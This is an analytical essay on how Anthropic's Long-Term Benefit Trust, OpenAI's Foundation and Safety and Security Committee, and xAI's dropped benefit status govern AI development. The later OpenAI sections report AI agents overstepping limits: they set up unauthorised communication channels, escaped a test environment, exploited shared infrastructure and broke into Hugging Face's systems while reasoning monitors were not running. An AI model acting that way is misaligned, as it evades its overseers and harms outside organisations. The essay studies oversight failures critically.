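Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, the company had given up this status by May 9, 2024, when Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission was still before a court. At OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, people who wanted to override the mission had to defeat its guardians in public. xAI had no such guardians, so it could drop its status with a filing, and the press took more than a year to notice.

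## An outside trust that elects directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's mission guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and do not sit on its board. Their main power is to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

Anthropic explained at the time that public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets its directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic meant the trust to fill that gap. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had a reason to test new models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might then release first.

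### Who the trustees are

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim without having beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim is the same as the company's. Trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have no duty to put safety first, and Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees could favour investors every time. The trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. It gives the public no such right, at least as the three lawyers describe it.

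The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year of interviews. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures. Trustees have since elected their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

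By January 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees left. That month the trustees added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. When he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, three trustees remained: Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October, which made at least four.

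Cuéllar's move matters because the design depends on trustees who have nothing to gain from the company, and a trustee who might want a senior job there could benefit even without owning shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's judgement in his seven months on the trust, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic could easily remove most of the doubt by promising not to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

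Expertise is another weakness. Anthropic chose the first trustees partly for their knowledge of AI safety, and Christiano had made his career in it. He left in April 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four trustees known to be serving has a comparable background, although Bernanke endorsed a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Trustees without technical training can hire advisers, but they will find it harder to tell when a reassuring briefing is incomplete.

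### What they can do

The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and cannot be sold. Nearly all of the trustees' formal power comes from this share, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But the trustees cannot halt a training run or a release, and they cannot dismiss anyone who works at the company. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive even once its powers had fully phased in, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Trustees who wanted a different chief executive would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote for one, or replace those directors, and the change would still need the support of a majority of the board.

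Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, found this reassuring. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis he told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely and gives trustees time to think, but it would also delay a dismissal that an emergency required.

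The trustees have better access to information than most outsiders. Morley and his colleagues write that they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data, or when a request would cost far more than it was worth. The right to request information also helps only if the trustees know what to ask for. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees often attend board meetings and give advice on policy and safety.

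The charter also entitles the trust to five days' notice of certain major transactions. These include a transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the charter by Zach Stein-Perlman on AI Lab Watch, his website tracking AI companies' safety practices. The trustees can object during those days but cannot veto the deal. Fried and Reiter found one stronger protection: the company cannot dilute the trust's directors by enlarging the board unless the trustees agree or get to fill at least half of the new seats.

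### A majority that lasted 38 days

Anthropic gave the trust the right to elect directors in stages. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, a second from July 2024, and a third from that November. Under the charter, the right to elect the third could have come as late as May 2027, but it took effect earlier because Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. They were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In April 2026, seventeen months after the trust became entitled to a majority, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority.

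The board then had seven members, so a majority meant four, but Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Fried and Reiter list the fourth as Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The most likely explanation is that she already held a seat filled by ordinary shareholders, the right to fill it passed to the trust in November 2024, and the trustees left her in it. That could formally count as an appointment, but keeping a founder on the board by default hardly provides an outside check on the founders.

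A later list in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gave a different answer. It put both Amodeis in the ordinary shareholders' seats in October and named Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, as the trust's third director, alongside Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth seat was empty because Kreps had stepped down on May 22. If the trust chose Liddell, it had a majority made up of outsiders for 38 days, from April 14 to May 22. If Daniela Amodei was the fourth director, it had no such majority in that period.

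With one seat empty, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so his side would have won any even split. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat, which was theirs to fill, but they left it vacant for more than four months. They may have been searching carefully or waiting for the company to settle its structure before the stock market listing, and the trust was also short of trustees from August. Still, the delay is some of the best public evidence of how the trust behaves, and it suggests that nobody there thought it was urgent for trust-elected directors to hold a majority.

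Even with four of the seven directors, the trust would sometimes have needed one more director's vote. Some decisions could require the consent of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by holders of preferred stock, the class that early investors buy. Four of seven is only 57 percent. An unpublished agreement with investors listed the decisions this rule covered. The rule is no longer in the charter, according to loops, who read the version Anthropic filed a few weeks before his October post. He thought the unpublished agreement probably still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers. But that seat does not appear in the structure Anthropic described for its listing, so the 61 percent rule no longer seems to constrain the trust.

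### Founder LLC and the November 2026 listing

Anthropic's founders had raised so much money from others that Dario Amodei and the other six founders each owned only about 2 percent of the company. One vote per share would have given the seven of them roughly 14 percent of the votes. Before the listing, Anthropic therefore created a separate entity, Founder LLC, and gave it one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists all the share classes.

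| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors, with few other votes |

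Classes E, F and T carry no claim on profits. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them decide how to use its majority. Those four would own about 8 percent of the company. Founders lose their place if they leave, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The special share begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so with three left, two people could still direct most of the votes.

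Anthropic justified this in its prospectus by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company wants to be able to make decisions that lose money in the short or even the long term, and it warned investors that it might. The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their shares to charitable causes. All seven have stayed together for more than five years, which gives the argument some support. But the company is asking the public to rely on their judgement, and the trust was meant to reduce the need for that.

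The listing also changed how Anthropic fills its seven-seat board. The trust elects three directors on its own, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but Boston 25 News reported from the prospectus that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the company expects the founders to control. With only three directors of its own, the trust would need the seventh director's vote to dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes.

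The founders can sit on that committee because of the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So Anthropic treats the trust as controlling the board under Nasdaq's rules, but the exemption helps the founders withhold the seat that would complete the trust's control.

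Jesse Fried told The Irish Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". He is right that investors have never been in charge. But the trust could once fill four of the seven board seats without anyone's permission, and now it can fill three. The founders can also outvote all other shareholders by themselves, so they no longer need the trust to protect the mission from investors. The trust could still serve as a check on the founders, but the new structure weakens it most in that role.

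The seventh seat can also be read more favourably. A director whom neither side can remove alone is freer than anyone else on the board, and might judge a dispute on its merits. But the two sides must first agree on someone. If they can't, the board goes back to three against three, and if the rule on ties survived the listing, the founders' side wins any tied vote.

### Is the trust powerless?

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman published "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless" on his site, AI Lab Watch. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholder votes could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. The company calls this supermajority removal right a "failsafe", and critics call it a "kill switch". Stein-Perlman suspected that Amazon and Google might hold much of the vote, in which case a few investors could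 remove the trust whenever they liked. Trustees who knew this might never do anything shareholders disliked, so the right would restrain them even if nobody used it.

He also argued that a company can easily publish a percentage, so Anthropic was probably withholding it because it would look bad. He worried that shareholders' right to "enforce" the trust might be another way to subvert it. He did not claim that the trust should be as strong as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need the power to step in if the trustees misbehaved.

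Israel answered part of this the same month, saying that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards any supermajority. Stein-Perlman later reported that someone independent had told him the enforcement right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if trustees broke the trust's own rules. He called that good news, though he had not verified it. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested that the trust's real purpose might be to free Anthropic's leaders from shareholders, and another replied that PBC status already did that. PBC status does protect directors from some lawsuits, but it does not stop shareholders from voting them out.

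Amazon and Google's decision to invest billions in Anthropic shows only that they thought a long pause unlikely, since investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the likely return is high enough. Other readers took the investments as proof that the trustees couldn't stop the company for a year. Investors still seem to think a long pause unlikely. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The Irish Times that investment managers called him repeatedly before the listing, and that few of their questions were about how the company was governed.

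Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and found some of the missing numbers. From November 2025, changing the trust's rights in the charter required either 85 percent of all general votes or a combination of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the first big funding round, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. Until that date, the second option required only a simple majority of each group, which he thought fairly low. Either way, at least 75 percent of the directors also had to agree. On a board of seven that means six, so any two directors could block the change.

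These thresholds are evidence against Stein-Perlman's inference from Anthropic's secrecy. The figure Anthropic had kept private turned out to be demanding for the years that matter most. Companies keep shareholder agreements private out of habit, and their lawyers rarely see any benefit in publishing more. But Stein-Perlman was right to be cautious about the charter as well, because the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, also governs the trust.

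The newest charter makes the trust agreement more important. According to loops, the charter has no provision that lets other shareholders override the trust. The Class T share can become an ordinary share only if the trustees consent. The removal right must therefore be in the trust agreement, and loops noted in October that the trust has no obligation to file that agreement publicly.

Suppose that the agreement also sets the threshold at 85 percent of general votes, and that Founder LLC's votes count. Outside shareholders have at most 49.9 percent, so they can't remove the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points, which is 70 percent of the votes that Founder LLC does not hold. They also own about 14 percent of the company directly, so they would need closer to 65 percent of everyone else's votes.

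Neither group could remove the trust alone, so it is most at risk when founders and investors agree, for instance if trustees tried to stop a profitable project that the founders believed was safe. OpenAI's directors faced that kind of united opposition in 2023. But if Founder LLC's votes don't count, outside investors might be able to remove the trust by themselves, even if the founders objected. Only the agreement would show whether those votes count.

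Fried and Reiter expect that a supermajority would leave the trust alone if humanity really were at risk, because many investors would side with the trustees and the rest would fear public anger or government intervention. That seems likely if the danger is obvious, but then the founders would probably act on it too, and the trustees would have little to do. The trustees matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and the company's leaders sincerely disagree with them about it. Investors would then know less than either side about who was right, and they would hear mostly from the company.

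As a modest remedy, Stein-Perlman suggested letting an auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion of it. It would be better for Anthropic to publish the agreement itself and the arrangement that governs what information the trustees can get, leaving out anything commercially sensitive if necessary. Until then, outsiders can work out fairly well what power the trust has to choose directors, but not how easily somebody could take that power away.

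### What the trustees have changed so far

Even a perfect trust agreement would not determine how the trustees behave. Stein-Perlman also posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers distinguished between governance that is ineffective by design and governance that is ineffective in practice. One argued that most boards are mediocre, and that outsiders should assume this one is too until they see strong evidence otherwise. He added that they should not lower that standard just because such evidence is hard to produce in public.

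Little such evidence exists. The trustees are not known to have removed a director or threatened to. Anthropic's prospectus mentions decisions that cost the company money, including its limits on who could use Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its choice not to build image and video generators. These decisions count in the leaders' favour, but they are weak evidence about the trust, because the leaders chose to make them and the trustees had no power to force them to. The trustees may well have advised restricting Mythos Preview, given how often they attend board meetings. But advice depends on the leaders' willingness to listen, and warranted trust requires a safeguard that would work even if they were unwilling.

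The trust didn't stop Anthropic from loosening its published safety policy in February 2026, either. The company's rules required it to consult the trustees about changes to the policy but left the decision to the board. People who think the change was sensible won't blame the trustees, but outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed, objected and were overruled, or never formed a firm view, because the trust publishes no record of its advice. The public would learn more from a short annual statement of what the trustees asked for and whether the company did it than from another distinguished appointment.

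### Compared with Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's arrangement is better than usual for the technology industry, where founder control is common. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk extra votes before it listed in June 2026. Neither company has a body like the trust, so nobody else can put a director on the board against the founder's wishes. Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves to use their majority, and they cannot use it to choose or dismiss the trust's three directors. Those three can therefore question management, ask for documents and vote no without risking their seats if the founders disapprove. Liddell and Narasimhan also make up the board's safety and risk committee.

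Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, a group that represents pension funds, told The Irish Times that Anthropic's founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves". That is true of shareholder votes, and it should worry more than just investors. Founder control lets founders ignore shareholders who want more caution, although it is usually defended as a way to stop shareholders from forcing a company to chase profit. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on that subject. If Anthropic's shareholders propose a safety measure that the founders dislike, Founder LLC can vote it down in the same way. The trustees could still take up the proposal, but they would have only three directors of their own to vote for it.

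## A committee that can halt a release: OpenAI

A committee of OpenAI's directors can stop a model's release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. One of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee that September, and the board gave the committee its own authority to stop releases. A year later, two state attorneys general made that authority one of the conditions for letting OpenAI restructure.

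In a restructuring that took effect on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit above it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, went from managing the whole business to only overseeing it. Because states supervise charities, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they secured 20 concessions before letting the restructuring proceed. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms, which closely match Delaware's.

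### What the Foundation kept

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create a new class of shares that carries a vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners who had fought the original plan, reports that a two-thirds vote of shareholders is enough, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company, so if every share carries one vote, the others would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes to remove a director it wanted to keep. OpenAI has since sold more shares, and the Foundation may now own about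 22 percent, which would lower that figure to 86 percent. Even if the other shareholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a large financial stake. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this stake could lead the committee to favour speed. The money belongs to a charity, not the directors, but a conscientious director might still think of the diseases it could help cure and find a delay harder to justify.

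### "Only the mission"

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary duty of PBC directors to balance profit against other interests. But on safety and security, the memorandum requires the company's charter to make directors consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule applies to both the committee and the company's board. Nothing Anthropic has published binds its directors as tightly.

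The rule depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which OpenAI has not explained. Delaying a dangerous model clearly counts, but a Pentagon contract, such as the one OpenAI signed in February 2026, or lobbying against a safety law might not. Someone has to classify each decision before the rule applies, and that person may be an executive who would prefer the ordinary duty.

Considering only the mission is also different from putting safety first. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions it. He may be too pessimistic, because the mission-only rule applies specifically to safety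 and security. But the rule only limits the motives directors may act on, so a director who sincerely believed that humanity would gain from an early release could approve one without breaking the rule, even if shareholders got rich from it.

### The committee's powers

The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. It can therefore act on a suspicion, or because it thinks a test is poor, without having to prove that a model has failed a test.

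The memorandum also promises an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and the company would spell out this right, but OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can stop a release, but not whether staff need its approval to run a risky test or to restart one that has gone wrong.

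The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The first chair under the new arrangement is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may observe all meetings of the company's board, and he receives the information it regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. These rights are broad, but they don't entitle him to learn about a problem that managers haven't reported to the company's directors.

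A separate clause could fill this gap. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about how much it needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the committee could have its own investigators inside OpenAI as soon as the Foundation's board asked for them.

The committee's power is less secure than it looks because the memorandum protects its authority but not its members' positions. The memorandum named Kolter as chair only for the day the restructuring closed. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so if Kolter halted a release that most of his fellow directors wanted, they could probably replace him with another director who sat only on the nonprofit board. The memorandum requires advance notice to California's attorney general of a material change to the committee's authority,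 but not of a change in its members.

### Who can enforce the agreement

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of the company every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of California. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

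An attorney general gets twenty-one days' notice of some transactions but cannot veto them. To stop one, he would have to persuade a judge, probably within the notice period, which does not start until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. He can hire experts for this at the Foundation's expense. But the Foundation has to pay only for work on transactions that require notice, so this would cover an expert on mergers and not one who could judge whether a model was safe.

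Attorneys general also have their older power over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would first have to prove that motive, which is difficult when directors can say they had the mission in mind. The paper therefore recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasoning at the time of each important decision. This would take almost no effort and would leave a record that a court could later compare with what the directors knew.

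Private citizens are in a much weaker position. The memorandum applies only to its parties, so a person harmed by an OpenAI model could not sue to enforce it. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued instead over what he called the betrayal of its original mission. The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*, in May 2026, left the new structure in place. Four months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that nobody had amended the company's charter. Even a successful suit of this kind would be an odd way to protect the public, because it depends on a plaintiff who has his own grievance and a fortune to spend, and who can settle whenever it suits him.

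The trial was still useful to outsiders because it put OpenAI's directors under oath. It produced the best public evidence that the committee has ever used its power.

### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback.

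This is stronger evidence than anyone can offer for Anthropic's trustees. Kolter testified under oath, the requests concerned actual models, and the company waited. The delays that followed requests for data may be even better evidence than the two formal delays, since they suggest that staff expect to have to answer the committee's questions.

But Kolter did not give the models, the dates, the lengths of the delays or the reasons. The lengths matter because a three-day delay to rerun a test costs very little, while a three-month delay that lets a rival take the market could cost billions. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything they objected to. The committee had existed for almost two years when he testified, so the requests may predate the restructuring. OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing the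 dates and lengths of the delays, without the models' names if necessary.

### What staff saw and decided, May to July 2026

The clearest test of the arrangement came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reconstructed what staff decided at each stage, mostly from OpenAI's own publications and its researchers' public statements. The group is a critic of OpenAI, so its account may be slanted, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the main events: the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

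The agents began using an improvised message board inside OpenAI on May 12. They were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. One of its teams noticed the messages that month but did not understand them. There is no public sign that anyone told the committee. It would be harsh to blame staff for that, because engineers often see strange behaviour, and the committee would soon stop reading the reports if it received one for every case.

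The June incident is harder to excuse, because people at OpenAI knew which test was causing the trouble and let it run. On June 27, the staff responding to suspicious agent activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". If the committee's approval right covers anything short of a release, it ought to cover the decision to let this test continue. Again, nothing public shows that the committee heard about it.

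On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched and rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Restarting was the most consequential decision of the episode, because the tests had already stopped and someone had to choose to start them again. Three days was long enough to call Kolter, who could have asked why the server had crashed and who would be watching when the tests restarted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone called him.

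The attack on Hugging Face followed at the weekend. About 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and disclosed it publicly on July 16. OpenAI took about a week to make the link.

OpenAI had tools that might have caught the attack. It already used monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it later acknowledged that they did not run on these evaluations. According to a heading in OpenAI's August technical report, its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was therefore watching the models it sold to customers more closely than a highly capable research model whose hacking ability it was testing with reduced safeguards. Somebody chose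 to run the tests that way, and the committee's written duties include overseeing such practices.

OpenAI did not mention the committee in its public account until July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident and said it was conducting a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It repeated this to Fortune three days later.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That judgement relies heavily on hindsight for May, but it seems fair for June 27 and July 7, because by then staff had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test. The group also points out that Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into other organisations' systems, but that this happened because of mistakes in setting up the tests. Of the three companies, only OpenAI found its problem early and then failed to fix it.

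OpenAI has never said what the committee knew before July 21. If staff told it nothing, it lacked the information to do its job. If it knew and let the tests resume, it showed poor judgement. It might also have urged caution and lost the argument, in which case its approval right is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI could say in one sentence which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

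### The release of Astra

The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, and that power became relevant in the weeks after the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also judged that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the most serious category in its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after publishing its report on the incident, and released Astra in early September.

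The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. It presumably allowed Astra's release, and it may have been right to, since OpenAI had by then promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and extra monitoring. But the committee published no reasons, and Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by the second week of September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee examined Astra closely or simply approved it.

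The plan in OpenAI's technical report has four parts: stronger security for its research systems, more monitoring, better alignment of the models, and a central process for responding to incidents. These are sensible engineering repairs, but none of the headings mentions the committee or either board. The plan also doesn't specify who outside the chain of command should hear about the next suspicious test before it resumes.

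### California goes to court

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring proceed, he said he had secured concessions ensuring that safety would be a priority (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He opened an investigation after the attack on Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. On November 16 he sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation in San Francisco.

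Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, an official with a subpoena learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. That is the best argument so far for giving a public authority legal power over an AI developer, whatever the court decides about the rest of the case.

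The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is based on the 2025 restructuring agreement, and he could have brought both against any company doing business in the state, including one with no nonprofit or safety committee. He may have chosen them because they are easier to prove, since neither requires showing what directors were thinking. But the lawsuit does not show that the agreement works, and nobody has yet asked a court to enforce the mission-only rule.

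The penalties Bonta can ask for are small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement or each misled customer as a separate one. Either way, the other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct.

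OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point has some merit, given what happened at Anthropic and Meta, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit also names the Foundation, so the charity could have to pay for conduct it was supposed to prevent. Under earlier arrangements, the guardians mostly had nothing to lose. The Foundation's individual directors are not defendants, so they still mainly risk embarrassment. But if the case goes far enough, the state could demand the committee's minutes and question its members, and the public might learn what they knew in June.

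### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. To have the Foundation dismiss one of the company's directors, those two would need at least four more votes, all from people who serve alongside that director.

Many of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Altman had invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. The two newest directors at the time, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, run companies that buy OpenAI's services. The 2025 agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to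 be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, considers the overlap a built-in conflict of interest. LAist reported in 2025 that a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had asked the attorneys general to transfer OpenAI's assets to an independent nonprofit. That would have produced a better charity, but it might have had no power to stop a release.

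The overlap is less damaging on safety than these critics suggest, at least in law. The mission-only rule binds both boards on safety, so a director who sits on both has the same duty on each. The directors of 2023 also suffered from knowing too little about how staff and Microsoft would react, and directors who attend the company's board meetings will be harder to surprise. The practical problem is that the same people approve the company's revenue targets and spending plans. A director who has just voted to build data centres on the assumption that a model will ship in the spring can't easily ignore that date when reviewing the model's safety.

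The committee is also short of time and help. Its members are part-time, and the company they oversee employs thousands of people. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation's first hires run grants, finance and operations, and that it was still looking for an executive director. By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. Taylor testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

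OpenAI may have staff working for the committee whom it hasn't announced. If it doesn't, the Foundation is at fault, because its board makes the final decision about what resources it needs. The directors have a contractual right to demand investigators at the company's expense. They have apparently not used it, even though their main difficulty in 2026 seems to have been that nobody told them what was happening in the laboratory. Five full-time technical staff with access to incident logs would probably help the committee more than another director would.

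### The first-year promises

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It met that deadline with seven weeks to spare. The OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9, 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would observe the company's board meetings without a vote. (The text actually promised that one "current" director would serve only on the nonprofit board, which could mean that somebody already there had to give up a seat at the company. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, and even its critics have accepted that.)

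Christiano is a far stronger appointment than the deadline required. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method used to train chatbots to follow human preferences. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote publicly that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, though he thought OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it rose to the occasion. Having said this publicly, he would at least find it awkward to keep quiet later.

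He is keeping his job as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict, he will not work on anything there that concerns OpenAI, or on any model evaluations. The arrangement protects the government's testing from OpenAI's influence, but it also removes one of the field's best-known experts from that testing and leaves the committee with another member with a second job.

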